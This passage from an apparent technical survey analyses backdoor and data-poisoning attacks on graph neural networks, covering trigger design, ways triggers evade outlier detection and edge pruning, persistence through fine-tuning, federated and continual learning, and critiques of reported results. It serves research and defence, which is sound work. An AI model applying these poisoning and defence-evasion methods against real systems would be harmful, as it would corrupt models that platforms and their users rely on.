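| Flickr | 80 | 88.6% | 97.4% | 0.0% | 90.3% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 75.0% | 96.6% | 0.0% | 93.1% |

About a tenth of the nodes had labels, so the poisoning rate was roughly 4% on Cora and 1% on OGB-arxiv. Without pruning, clean accuracy was at most 1.4 percentage points below that of a clean model, although the clean Flickr model was only 46% accurate. On OGB-arxiv, a one-node trigger succeeded 83% of the time and a two-node trigger 99%.

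On Pubmed, which has three classes, even the random-subgraph attack had a success rate of 22% after pruning. Most of these successes were probably on nodes that the model would put in the target class anyway, so a rate of about 20% on Pubmed should count as failure.

Dai and colleagues did not report how often UGBA's triggers fool a clean model, so we cannot separate the effect of the backdoor from that of the added nodes in their results. They compared UGBA with two attacks that add nodes only at test time. Against three defended models on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, those attacks had success rates of 42% to 79%, while UGBA's were at least 94%. This suggests that tampering with the training data helps a lot, but well-chosen nodes can evidently often fool a model without it.

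### DPGBA: triggers that look like ordinary data

Cosine similarity compares the direction of two feature vectors and ignores their length, so UGBA's penalty does not discourage an attacker from scaling up the trigger nodes' features. In the Cora example, the attack failed when $v$ had ten ordinary neighbours. If the attacker changes the trigger nodes' features from $(1, 1)$ to $(5, 5)$, their similarity to $v$ is still 0.71, but "theory" now scores 2.08 against 1.28 for "genetic algorithms".

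Zhang and Dai (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that UGBA exploits this loophole. On Pubmed, the features of UGBA's and GTA's triggers lay far from those of genuine papers. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds data, and deleted the 3% of nodes it rebuilt worst. Both attacks' success rates fell to zero. The random-subgraph attack, with features drawn to match the average and spread of real ones, kept its already low success rate of about 30%.

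Their own attack, DPGBA (Distribution Preserving Graph Backdoor Attack), uses the same kind of generator as UGBA and adds a discriminator. This is a second network, $f_d$, that estimates the probability that a node is genuine. The two networks train against each other on

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \sum_{v_i \in V_s} \log f_d(v_i) + \sum_{g \in T_P} \log\big(1 - f_d(g)\big)$$

where $T_P$ is the set of triggers and $V_s$ a set of genuine nodes. The discriminator's updates raise $\mathcal{L}_D$ and the generator's updates lower it. If the discriminator gives a trigger a 10% chance of being genuine, that trigger contributes $\log 0.9 = -0.11$. If the generator improves the trigger until the discriminator gives it 90%, the contribution drops to $\log 0.1 = -2.30$.

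$V_s$ leaves out unusual nodes. Real graphs contain outliers, and a generator that learnt to copy them would produce triggers that an outlier detector removes. Zhang and Dai therefore first run an autoencoder on the clean graph and keep only the nodes that it reconstructs reasonably well.

Plausible triggers are harder for a model to learn than extreme ones. Zhang and Dai found that the discriminator alone made the attack weaker than GTA and UGBA, so they added a second loss, $\mathcal{L}_E$. Minimizing it trains the triggers to give all poisoned nodes similar representations in the surrogate model, and to bring these representations closer to the target class than to other classes. The trigger then outweighs the node's own features.

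DPGBA also concentrates on nodes that resist the attack. In $\mathcal{L}_T$, the surrogate's loss on the target label, each node has a weight of $\exp(-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the surrogate already gives to the target label. A node with $p = 0.9$ has a weight of 0.41, and one with $p = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.90. The complete objective is

$$\min_{\theta_g} \max_{\theta_d}\ \big[\, \mathcal{L}_T + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_E + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_D \,\big]$$

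where $\theta_d$ stands for the discriminator's weights, and $\mathcal{L}_T$ and $\mathcal{L}_E$ use a surrogate trained on the poisoned graph, as in UGBA. Increasing $\alpha$ makes the triggers more ordinary and, in tests without a defence, less effective.

Zhang and Dai again used three-node triggers but picked the poisoned nodes at random. These are their results with a GCN as the victim:

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | UGBA | DPGBA | DPGBA after outlier removal |
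|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 98.3% | 97.7% | 94.4% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 93.1% | 92.3% | 91.2% |
| Flickr | 160 | 96.9% | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 99.4% | 95.6% | 93.2% |

UGBA's attack success rate after outlier removal was exactly zero on all four datasets. This is odd for Pubmed, where even an ineffective attack should score about 20%, so Zhang and Dai may have counted every deleted trigger as a failure. They also poisoned three and a half times as many nodes on OGB-arxiv as Dai and colleagues had. DPGBA lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points.

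The attacker had an advantage in this test because DPGBA chooses its genuine nodes with the same outlier detector that the defender uses. But the attack also kept at least 90.9% against five other detectors, so it had not learned to evade only that one.

Looking ordinary and resembling the victim node are separate requirements for a trigger. Zhang and Dai had to add UGBA's similarity penalty to DPGBA to get past edge pruning, and the success rates were then between 88.6% and 94.7%. The outlier-removal figures printed beside these rates are identical to those for the version without the penalty, so the paper does not seem to show a single set of triggers that evades both defences, although such triggers may well exist.

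A simpler check, for feature values other than 0 and 1, might catch both UGBA and DPGBA on Cora, where all genuine features are binary. The two attacks' generators, as their papers describe them, round only the links and can give a trigger node features such as 0.37 or −2. A realistic attacker would have to round the features too, and neither paper measures how much of the success rate would remain.

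### GCBA: a trigger planted without labels

UGBA and DPGBA both need false labels, which Xia, Zhao and colleagues consider easy to find with simple filtering (*Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*). Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoid false labels by attacking a form of training that uses no labels (*Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks*).

Graph contrastive learning makes two altered copies of a graph, called views, for example by dropping edges at random from each. It trains an encoder, a GNN that outputs a representation for every node, to give the same node similar representations in both views and different nodes dissimilar ones. A user can then train a classifier on these representations with few labels.

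In the poisoning version of GCBA, the attacker links a trigger node to some nodes that belong to the target class. Suppose each of the two views drops 30% of the edges. The link then survives in both views 49% of the time, and the encoder receives the trigger together with the features of the target class, as in an ordinary clean-label attack. The link survives in only one view 42% of the time, and training then pulls the representation of the node with the trigger towards that of the same node without it. In the remaining 9% of cases, the link disappears from both views and the trigger has no effect.

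Zhang, Chen and colleagues argue that the case with one surviving link is just what the attacker wants, because a node with a trigger comes to resemble a target-class node. This argument has a gap, because the node already belongs to the target class, so an encoder could satisfy the training goal by ignoring the trigger. The attack depends on the trigger also working on nodes of other classes, which has to be tested by experiment. They report high success rates on several datasets and say their tests confirm that both cases contribute.

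GCBA handles features of 0 and 1 properly. The attacker starts with a feature vector $\delta_0$ for the trigger node and searches for a vector $p$ that marks which entries to flip:

$$\delta = \delta_0 + (1 - 2\delta_0) \odot p$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. If $\delta_0 = (1, 0, 0)$ and $p = (1, 0, 1)$, the result is $(0, 0, 1)$. During the search, the entries of $p$ can take any value between 0 and 1, which allows the attacker to use gradients. The method gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1 and keeps only the $K$ largest, so that few features change.

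GCBA has two other versions. In one, the attacker fine-tunes a trained encoder so that nodes with the trigger resemble a few known target-class nodes, while clean nodes keep their old representations. In the other, the attacker cannot change the encoder and only searches for a trigger node that already produces this resemblance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues call this a "natural backdoor", but it is closer to an adversarial example that works on many nodes, because the attacker plants nothing in the encoder.

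The original GCBA attack adds a node as its trigger, but Yu and colleagues describe GCBA as changing the features of the poisoned nodes themselves and adding nothing to the graph. They may have tested a modified version, so their results for GCBA may not apply to the original.

### Triggers written into the features

If the attacker adds no nodes or edges, a defender has no suspicious link to cut. The trigger can also be stronger. In the Cora example, suppose the attacker only puts the rare word into $v$, whose features become $(1, 1)$. After two layers, $v$ ends at $(1, 0.44)$, compared with $(1, 0.25)$ for the three-node trigger, because its own features enter its average directly and come back through its neighbours. The neighbours also change more, so with $w = 6$ the model would now mislabel $a$ and $b$ as well. This is an extreme case, since $a$ and $b$ have no other links to dilute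 the change.

Earlier attacks also used node features. Yu and colleagues describe a dirty-label attack, EBA, which uses an explanation tool to choose where to put the trigger and then changes some of the node's features. *PerCBA*, by Yang, Li and colleagues, presents a clean-label attack on node classification. As Yu and colleagues explain it, the attacker takes training nodes that already have the target label and uses a generator to produce altered features for them. The graph changes from $(A, X, Y)$ to $(A, \tilde X, Y)$, where $Y$ stands for the labels. At test time, the attacker makes the same kind of change to a node of another class.

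As in other clean-label attacks, the model can classify the poisoned nodes from their genuine features, so the trigger works only if the model gives a few features far too much weight. Yu and colleagues found this pattern in models trained on GCBA and PerCBA data, and they base part of their defence on it. Xia and colleagues try to make their attack less conspicuous by keeping most features of each poisoned node consistent with its true label.

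*SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also leaves the structure of the graph intact. According to *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026), it looks for the features that matter most across the whole graph, then gives them values optimised to raise the attack success rate. This should waste fewer changes than altering features at random. A similarity check can still detect the trigger, however, because changing a node's features also changes how well it matches its existing neighbours. In the example, the similarity of $v$ and $a$ drops from 1 to 0.71 when $v$ gains the rare word. That drop is small enough to pass the check, but a larger change to the features might not pass.

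An attacker can even plant a backdoor without changing the training graph. *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024) changes only the training labels. The trigger must then be a pattern that some genuine nodes already have. For instance, an attacker might change the label to "theory" on papers that contain the rare word, and later add the word to a paper that they want the model to mislabel.

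### What the attacker has to control

The attacks make quite different demands on the attacker during training:

| Attack | Training labels | Features of existing nodes | New nodes and edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA, DPGBA | False labels for unlabelled nodes | Unchanged | Three nodes for each poisoned node |
| GCBA (poisoning version) | Unchanged | Unchanged | A trigger node linked to target-class nodes |
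| PerCBA | Unchanged | Changed on target-class nodes | None |
| Label-only attack | Changed | Unchanged | None |

SPEAR and PerCBA both require the attacker to change existing features, but they add no nodes or edges. UGBA and DPGBA assume the attacker can access the training data and use it to train the surrogate. GCBA's poisoning version requires a clean copy of the dataset but no knowledge of the training method. Like PerCBA, it also requires the attacker to know which nodes really belong to the target class.

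How hard these demands are to meet depends on the platform. Adding nodes is often easy. Anyone can open a social media account, and Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest adding a node to a citation graph by publishing a dummy paper. False labels are harder to arrange if the platform's own staff assign them. Dai and colleagues argue that changing the features of existing nodes is impractical because those nodes belong to other people. That is a serious objection to PerCBA and SPEAR at the training stage, unless the attacker supplies the dataset or already owns some of the accounts in it.

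At test time, the feature attacks are easier for an attacker who only wants to disguise their own account, because they can edit their profile without creating other accounts. To change the prediction for a stranger's account, they would need an attack such as UGBA, and the platform would have to let fake accounts link to that stranger without permission.

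## Can a backdoor enter through pre-training, prompts or shared training?

UGBA and DPGBA assume a victim who trains one supervised model on a poisoned graph. Many users instead download a pre-trained encoder, train a model jointly with other organisations, or keep updating a model as new data arrives. An attacker may control only one part of this process, so the backdoor has to survive any training that follows.

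### Encoders that users download

A graph prompt is a way to adapt a pre-trained encoder to a new task with little computation. The user adds a small set of learnable numbers to the input graph or to the encoder's hidden layers, while the encoder's weights stay frozen. A graph foundation model is an encoder pre-trained on graphs from several domains so that it can serve many tasks.

GTA also altered pre-trained encoders, but its attacker had a sample of the user's data. Lyu, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning*, describe an attack, CrossBA, that does without one. The attacker trains and publishes the encoder, and knows nothing about the later task, its classes or the prompt method. With no class to aim at, CrossBA uses the representation of the trigger itself as the target:

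$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bdk}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{G \in D} \Big[ -\text{sim}\big(E(G \oplus \Delta), E(\Delta)\big) + \lambda\, \text{sim}\big(E(G \oplus \Delta), E(G)\big) \Big]$$

Here $E$ is the encoder, $D$ the set of pre-training graphs, $\Delta$ a trigger of three linked nodes, and $G \oplus \Delta$ the graph $G$ with the trigger attached. With $\lambda = 1$, a triggered graph that has a similarity of 0.1 to the trigger and 0.9 to its own clean version contributes 0.8 to the loss. If training reverses the two similarities, the graph contributes −0.8. Other terms in the full objective keep the encoder useful on clean graphs.

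All triggered graphs end up with nearly the same representation, so almost any classifier the user adds gives them the same label. Lyu and colleagues report success rates above 85%, with accuracy losses below six percentage points, for three prompt methods. In some of these tests, they moved the encoder to a different domain, such as from Amazon products to Cora papers.

However, the attacker cannot choose the label. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested CrossBA on the foundation model GCOPE in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*. The attack sent every triggered Cora paper to a single class. Because Cora has seven classes, they count the success rate for a label chosen in advance as one in seven, or 14.3%.

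Their own attack, GFM-BA, gives the attacker this choice in three steps:

1. The attacker computes the encoder's representations of the pre-training graphs and picks several that lie far apart.
2. They train a trigger generator that takes the victim node's features and one of these representations. It outputs the features of a three-node trigger that moves the victim towards that representation.
3. Once a user has deployed a model, the attacker tries triggers for different representations until one produces the label they want.

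Across three foundation models and five datasets, GFM-BA produced the chosen label 79% to 100% of the time. The attack's last step needs feedback from the user's model. Luo and colleagues suggest an attacker could get this from a public ranking of papers or a shop's recommendations.

GFM-BA leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, like the "natural backdoor" version of GCBA, although Luo and colleagues write of a compromised encoder. Anyone with the encoder and its pre-training graphs could therefore train the generator for an attack, so choosing an honest publisher would give a user little protection.

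If the user also fine-tunes the encoder, this might still break the link between trigger and label. Luo and colleagues therefore estimate which weights fine-tuning will change most and add random noise to them while training the generator, so that the triggers depend less on those weights. After fine-tuning, the model still put 96% to 99% of nodes with GFM-BA triggers in a single class. But the test was mild, since users had only five labelled nodes per class and CrossBA, which has no such protection, lost at most 9.4 percentage points.

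### Malicious prompts

An attacker can also leave the encoder clean and supply a backdoored prompt. *Are You Using Reliable Graph Prompts?* (2024) proposes an attack in which the attacker trains a prompt and its small classifier on a private poisoned graph, so that the prompt and a trigger together lead to the target label, and then publishes both. The paper found the random-subgraph attack, GTA and UGBA ineffective with a frozen encoder, probably because poisoned data can then change only the prompt and the classifier. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) extends attacks on prompt tuning to foundation models that include a language model.

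### Triggers for an unknown training method

An attacker who can only add fake accounts to a public network does not know whether others will use the data for supervised training, contrastive learning or prompt learning. Liu and Li (2025), in *Cross-Paradigm Graph Backdoor Attacks with Promptable Subgraph Triggers*, found that existing attacks weaken badly when the victim uses a different type of learning from the one the triggers were prepared for. On Pubmed, triggers that UGBA had prepared with a supervised GCN succeeded 92.5% of the time against a supervised GAT, but only 38.2% of the time against GraphPrompt, a prompt-learning method. DPGBA fell from 92.6% to 19.6%, which is below the one-in-three rate expected from random guessing among Pubmed's three classes.

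Their own attack, CP-GBA, also poisons the training graph and uses false labels, but it prepares the triggers differently:

1. The attacker trains a clean GCN and cuts small subgraphs out of the training graph, each around a node of the target class.
2. They cluster the subgraphs by their representations and keep the most representative ones. These form the condensed trigger set.
3. They take a frozen encoder, pre-trained on Cora by contrastive learning, and train a prompt and a classifier for it on clean and poisoned nodes.
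4. With the prompt and the classifier fixed, they adjust the triggers so that unlabelled nodes with a trigger get the target label. A penalty like UGBA's keeps linked nodes similar. Steps 3 and 4 alternate.
5. They attach the finished triggers to the poisoned nodes and release the graph.

Each node $v$ gets the trigger that suits it best. For trigger $t_i$ with $n$ nodes, the score is

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \in t_i} \cos(h_v, h_j)$$

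where $h_v$ and $h_j$ are the representations of $v$ and of the trigger's nodes. For example, a two-node trigger with similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 scores 0.70. One with 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.75, so the attacker would use the second. On Cora, a set of 20 triggers was enough, and making them larger than five nodes brought little more.

Liu and Li argue that a trigger and a prompt do similar work, since both are small additions that steer an encoder, and that a trigger trained alongside prompts should therefore transfer as well as prompts do. They support this with a theorem that some addition to the graph can always produce the desired representation. The theorem does not show that a five-node trigger is large enough, so the argument rests on the experiments. These are the success rates averaged over supervised, contrastive and prompt-learning victims:

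| Dataset | UGBA | DPGBA | CP-GBA | CP-GBA against RIGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 63% | 44% | 96% | 89% |
| Pubmed | 70% | 67% | 96% | 90% |
| Facebook | 65% | 48% | 94% | 88% |
| OGB-arxiv | 70% | 73% | 92% | 91% |

RIGBD is a defence that drops edges at random to find poisoned nodes. Edge pruning and outlier removal lowered CP-GBA's averages by at most one percentage point.

The prompt step's contribution is less clear. Liu and Li repeated the attack with other ways of training the triggers. On Pubmed, the success rate was 93% to 99% with three prompt methods, 87% to 88% with two contrastive methods, and 86% to 87% with two supervised ones. On Cora, one of the prompt methods did worse than both supervised ones. If even supervised training gives such high rates, much of CP-GBA's lead over UGBA must come from the trigger set. But the clean accuracies reported with these results are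 41% to 51% for the prompt methods and 84% to 85% for the supervised ones, which looks more like a comparison of victim models than of ways to train triggers. In that case, the results would show that the attack works in all three paradigms.

The averages also include some very weak models, such as GraphPrompt, which classified only 43.3% of Pubmed papers correctly without any attack. Since the triggers start as genuine pieces of the target class, they would probably push some victims towards that class even in a clean model.

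### One participant among several

In federated learning, several participants, called clients, train one model without pooling their data. A server sends the current model to each client. The clients train it on their own graphs and return the results, which the server averages. An attacker who is one of the clients can poison only their own graphs, and the averaging weakens the effect. With five clients, if the attacker's training raises a weight by 1 and the others leave it unchanged, the shared weight rises by only 0.2. But the attacker can repeat this in the next round.

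Xu, Koffas and Picek (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat*, compared two versions of a backdoor attack on shared training for graph classification. In the distributed version, several malicious clients each plant their own small random subgraph. In the centralised version, a single client plants a large trigger made of all these subgraphs. Most tests had five clients, two or three of them malicious, and each malicious client poisoned 20% of its graphs.

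The distributed attack usually did as well as the centralised attack or better. On NCI1 with a GAT, its success rate was 17.5% higher with two malicious clients and 20.7% higher with three. Clean accuracy mostly fell by about two percentage points, but by as much as eight or nine on COLLAB and IMDB-BINARY (a set of graphs of actors).

This does not prove that splitting the trigger helps, because two malicious clients also poison about twice as much data as one. When Xu and colleagues gave all the malicious clients the same small trigger, the attack was no stronger than with different ones. Trigger size mattered a great deal. On TRIANGLES, a synthetic dataset with ten classes, enlarging each small trigger from 15% to 30% of the average graph raised the distributed attack's success rate from 9% to 80%.

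In the centralised attack, any one of the small subgraphs often worked as well as the whole trigger, although the model had only seen them together. Earlier work on images had found the opposite. Xu and colleagues point out that the parts of an image trigger sit next to each other, whereas the parts of a graph trigger are placed on random nodes, so the model learns them separately. The model may also have learnt to react to any dense patch, as tests by Zhang, Jia and colleagues suggested. Removing part of a trigger may therefore not stop the attack.

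Certified defences for federated graph learning exist, but Xu and colleagues tested three ordinary ones, FoolsGold, Robust Learning Rate (RLR) and FLAME:

- FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, on the assumption that attackers act alike. With a single attacker on TRIANGLES and GraphSAGE as the model, it did the reverse of what it should. The attacker got a weight of 1 and all four honest clients got 0. The success rate rose by about 20%, and clean accuracy fell by more than 20%.
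- RLR looks at whether clients agree on the direction in which each weight should move, and can reverse an update. It cut the success rate on PROTEINS_full, a set of protein graphs, by up to 60%, but raised it on TRIANGLES. Clean accuracy on NCI1 and PROTEINS_full dropped to around 50%, which makes the model useless.
- FLAME combines robust averaging with added noise. With a GCN or GAT, it stopped the attacks on TRIANGLES almost completely, but reduced them by only about 10% on the two molecular datasets. With GraphSAGE, the success rate went up.

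These conditions were difficult for the defences because at least two of the five clients were malicious in the distributed attack, and RLR assumes few attackers. The attackers also poisoned their data in every round, so the experiments do not show how long the backdoor would last after they left.

### A model that keeps learning

In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who leaves after the first task in continual learning, where a model learns a series of tasks one after another, each with new classes. To stop the model from forgetting earlier tasks, the system may replay stored examples, penalise changes to important weights or freeze some weights. The attacker has complete control over the first task, including the loss function and the weights. This could be a contractor who builds the first version of a fraud detector and hands it over.

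Ordinary backdoors fade as the model learns new tasks. BadGCL tries to make the backdoor resemble the knowledge that the system wants to keep. The attacker first trains a clean model on the first task. With its weights fixed, they optimise a small trigger graph with three main aims besides producing the target label:

- The gradient of the backdoor loss should point in a similar direction to the gradient of the clean loss, so that the same weight changes serve both.
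- The trigger should shift a node's representation by a similar amount and in a similar direction at every layer.
- The trigger should have a chosen density, so that it does not stand out.

The attacker then trains the model briefly on clean and poisoned examples. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$ be the clean loss on the first task, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$ the backdoor loss and $\theta_t$ the weights after task $t$. The argument for why this lasts starts from

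$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta_t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}(\theta_t) + \Phi(\theta_t)$$

where $\Phi$ is simply the gap between the two losses. Protection against forgetting keeps $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$ low. If the gap also stays small, the backdoor loss has to stay low too. With a clean loss of 0.15 and a gap of 0.10, for example, the backdoor loss is 0.25, which corresponds to a probability of about 78% for the target label.

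This reasoning has a weakness, because the attacker measures the clean gradient after training on the first task, when it should be close to zero and its direction could be mostly noise. Still, the gradient term seems to matter in practice. When Li and colleagues removed it in a test on a graph of shop products, the backdoor did not persist well.

CoraFull, a larger version of Cora, gives 35 tasks of two classes each. The table shows results after the last task for a system that replays old information. In the easier setting, the model is given each node's task and chooses between two classes. In the harder one, it chooses among all 70. Li and colleagues adapted P-Trojan, an attack on language models, to graphs.

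| Attack | Success rate, 2 classes | Success rate, 70 classes | Clean accuracy, 70 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 78.1% |
| UGBA | 54.5% | 3.1% | 15.9% |
| P-Trojan | 89.4% | 67.9% | 58.7% |
| BadGCL | 99.5% | 98.7% | 77.9% |

UGBA's 54.5% means little, because guessing between two classes would give about 50%. Its clean accuracy of 15.9% is also suspicious. The attacker poisoned a small part of one task and left the other 34 clean, which seems too little to make the model fail on nearly everything. Li and colleagues may have adapted the older attacks in a way that damaged the model, so BadGCL's lead over those attacks is less informative than BadGCL's own results.

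BadGCL's success rate stayed high when the task order changed and when defences were applied. On Reddit, with the tasks in random order and a different first task each time, its average success rate was 97.5% in the easier setting and 93.0% in the harder one. Of five defences tested on CoraFull, the most effective lowered the success rate in the harder setting from 98.7% to 89.4%, but it also lowered clean accuracy by nine percentage points.

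### Making the model predict a false link

In link prediction, the attacker wants the model to predict a link between two unconnected nodes, for example so that a shop recommends a certain product to a certain customer. A link has no features of its own to alter, and a trigger attached to one node may barely affect the other, so *Link-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) builds the trigger around both nodes.

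The attacker picks two unlinked nodes in the training graph, adds a few fake nodes and connects them at random. They then use the model's gradients, or those of a surrogate model if they cannot see the original, to choose better links within this group and better features for the fake nodes, leaving the existing nodes' features unchanged. Training on such examples teaches the model that the pattern means "linked". Later, the attacker builds the same pattern around another pair to make the model predict a link between them. Zheng and colleagues report that the attack beat earlier ones on five datasets and five link-prediction models, both with and without access to the model.

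The trigger may achieve part of this success without a backdoor. Suppose a clean model averages each node with its neighbours and scores a pair by the dot product of their representations. Two isolated nodes with the features $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ score 0. If the attacker links both to a fake node with the features $(1, 1)$, their representations become $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, and the score rises to 1. Shared neighbours are a normal sign that two nodes belong together, and some of the oldest link-prediction methods simply count them. A fair test would therefore also apply the trigger to a clean model and subtract the false links it produces there.

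## What in a graph neural network makes a backdoor easy to plant?

GNNs are vulnerable to backdoors because message passing carries a trigger's features into the victim's prediction, training often uses few labels, and outsiders can add to many graphs. Only message passing is specific to graphs, but it makes the other two weaknesses more serious.

### How much weight a trigger gets

Suppose a victim node has $d$ neighbours and the attacker links $t$ trigger nodes to it. A layer that averages then takes the mean over $d + 1 + t$ nodes, and the trigger's share of the result is

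$$\frac{t}{d + 1 + t}$$

| Trigger nodes linked to the victim | 2 neighbours | 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 1.9% |
| 3 | 50% | 5.6% |

The first row usually applies. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) notes that attacks typically join the trigger to the victim by an edge, and that the trigger node on this edge passes on the influence of the other trigger nodes. In the Cora example, where two more trigger nodes connect to the victim through the first, the trigger's total share after two layers is 25% for a paper with two neighbours and would be 1.5% for one with 50.

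UGBA can scale up the trigger's features to compensate for the trigger's small share of a node's average. A single trigger node needs features 13 times as large to move the average of a node with 50 neighbours as far as that of a node with two.

The GCN's scaling helps the attacker. It gives each neighbour $u$ of $v$ the weight $1/\sqrt{(d_u + 1)(d_v + 1)}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are their numbers of links, so a fake account linked only to the victim gets more weight than an account with many links. The fake account's weight is 0.35 if the victim has two genuine neighbours and 0.098 if it has 50. That is a fall by a factor of 3.6, compared with 13 under a plain average. The weights do not add up to 1, so the fake account's share of the total also depends on how many links the other neighbours have. With 50 genuine neighbours, its share is 9% if they have 50 links each and 3% if they have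 four each.

Attention can offset the dilution of a trigger node's influence among many neighbours. A graph attention network (GAT) scores each neighbour and weights it in proportion to the exponential of its score. If the trigger node scores 4 points more than every other node, it gets 52% of the weight even with 50 other neighbours. Training on poisoned nodes pushes the model towards such scores, though a GAT could equally learn to ignore an unfamiliar neighbour.

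Message passing weakens a trigger written into the victim's own features. An ordinary network takes only those features as input, so it receives the trigger at full strength. A graph layer that averages a node's features with those of its $d$ neighbours gives the node's own features a weight of $1/(d+1)$, which is 33% with two neighbours and 2% with 50. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* analyses both kinds of trigger together by leaving out the learnt weights and ReLU. The representations after $l$ layers are then $\bar A^l X$, where $\bar A$ holds the averaging weights and $X$ the node features. If the links stay the same, a change $\Delta x_u$ in the features of node $u$ moves the representation of $v$ by $(\bar A^l)_{vu}\, \Delta x_u$. The attacker therefore needs either a large weight or a large change, and *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) bases a defence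 on this requirement.

### Do well-connected nodes resist?

Zhang, Ma and Dai prove a bound on the probability that a node $v_i$ with a trigger gets the target label:

$$P\big(f(v_i) = y_t\big) \le 2m \exp\left(-\frac{\deg_i\, (1-\gamma)^2\, \lVert \mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_i} \rVert_2^2}{2m S^2}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the number of features, $S$ is the largest value a feature can take, and $\mu_y$ is the average features of class $y$. $\gamma$ is the share of trigger nodes among the nodes that matter most to the prediction, and $\deg_i$ is the victim's number of links. The bound falls as $\deg_i$ rises, which agrees with the arithmetic above.

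In practice the bound is too loose to offer any protection. Cora has 1,433 features with a maximum value of 1. Even if $\gamma$ were 0 and the squared distance between the two class averages were 10, which is generous for such sparse features, the bound would drop below 1 only once a paper had about 2,280 links, while the average paper in Cora has four.

BA-Logic, the clean-label attack in the same paper, provides better evidence. Zhang, Ma and Dai measured how little a model uses the triggers of earlier attacks when the labels stay correct. On Cora, only 42% of the three most important nodes in predictions for poisoned nodes belonged to the trigger with UGBA, and 12% with a random subgraph. So for a backdoor to work, message passing must deliver the trigger and the model must also learn to rely on it.

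BA-Logic picks poisoned nodes that belong to the target class but that a clean model is unsure about. It measures the importance of a node by how strongly the target-class score reacts to small changes in that node's features. While training the generator, it adds the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\ T - (I_{\text{trigger}} - I_{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where $I_{\text{trigger}}$ and $I_{\text{clean}}$ are the total importance of the trigger nodes and of the genuine nodes around the victim. With $T = 32$, a trigger importance of 50 and a clean importance of 30 give a penalty of 12. The attack's success rates were between 95% and 100% on four datasets, whereas no earlier attack exceeded 72%.

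The best margin $T$ was 32 on Cora and 72 on OGB-arxiv, where the average paper has about 14 links. Zhang, Ma and Dai attribute the higher margin to the larger number of clean neighbours, which dilute the trigger so that it has to be more dominant. The explanation is reasonable, but the two graphs also differ in size, features and number of classes. A direct test would compare attack success rates on nodes with few and many links in the same graph.

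### Does the type of GNN matter?

The type of GNN has made little difference to the success of actual attacks. BA-Logic's success rates on a GCN, a GAT and a GIN were within 4.2 percentage points of each other on every dataset. The success rate of the clean-label version of UGBA varied by at most 5.2 points. Khan and colleagues report success rates of more than 99.7% for their multi-target attack on four types of GNN.

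Models that sample neighbours resisted BA-Logic slightly better. If a model draws 10 of a victim's 51 neighbours, it includes a single trigger node about 20% of the time and gives it a share of one eleventh when it does. The average share is 1.8%, almost the same as without sampling, so sampling mainly makes the trigger unreliable. It reduced the attack's success most in FastGCN, which draws a fixed number of nodes for each layer from the whole graph. Of three samplers for another model, GraphSAINT, the attack worked best against the one that follows random walks, probably because a walk can collect the whole trigger.

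Homophily does not seem to be necessary for a backdoor either. On four graphs where linked nodes often belong to different classes, BA-Logic succeeded 94% to 99% of the time. One of the models was LINKX, which feeds each node's list of links into an ordinary neural network instead of averaging neighbours. Any model that uses links may therefore be vulnerable.

Worst-case calculations show larger differences between architectures. In *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024) used a method for very wide networks to calculate which predictions provably stay the same when an attacker slightly changes the features of some nodes. Among the GNNs, GIN and GraphSAGE had the fewest such predictions. As a possible reason, Gosch and colleagues note that the versions they used of both architectures add up features.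 A sum does not shrink a trigger's contribution as the number of neighbours grows. But they warn that the method is more exact for some architectures than others, which could account for part of the ranking.

They also varied the number of links in artificial graphs of 200 nodes. More links made predictions less vulnerable to small feature changes but more vulnerable to large ones. The effect reversed at about 5% of the gap between the two classes. A likely reason is that a well-connected node dilutes what it receives from each neighbour but also passes its own features on to more nodes. Having many links therefore protects a victim node better than it protects a graph in which the attacker controls some of the well-connected nodes.

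### How much of the labelled data the attacker needs

UGBA's ten poisoned nodes in Cora sound negligible beside 2,708, but few of those nodes have labels. Dai and colleagues set aside 20% of the nodes for testing, which leaves 2,166 in the training graph, and give labels to "10%". This means 217 nodes if they took the percentage of the training graph, or 271 if they took it of all nodes. The ten poisoned nodes come from the unlabelled ones and add to this number:

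| Compared with | Share of poisoned nodes |
|---|---|
| All nodes in Cora | 0.4% |
| All nodes with labels | 3.6% to 4.4% |
| Nodes labelled as the target class, if the seven classes are equal | 20% to 24% |

The last row matters most for learning the backdoor. Between a fifth and a quarter of the training examples labelled with the target class carry a trigger. With Kipf and Welling's 20 labels per class, the share would be a third.

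UGBA poisoned more nodes on larger graphs, but they made up a smaller share of the labelled nodes, about 2% on Pubmed and 1% on OGB-arxiv. Having fewer labelled nodes therefore seems to reduce the number of nodes an attacker has to alter, but the graphs differ in too many other ways for this comparison to prove it.

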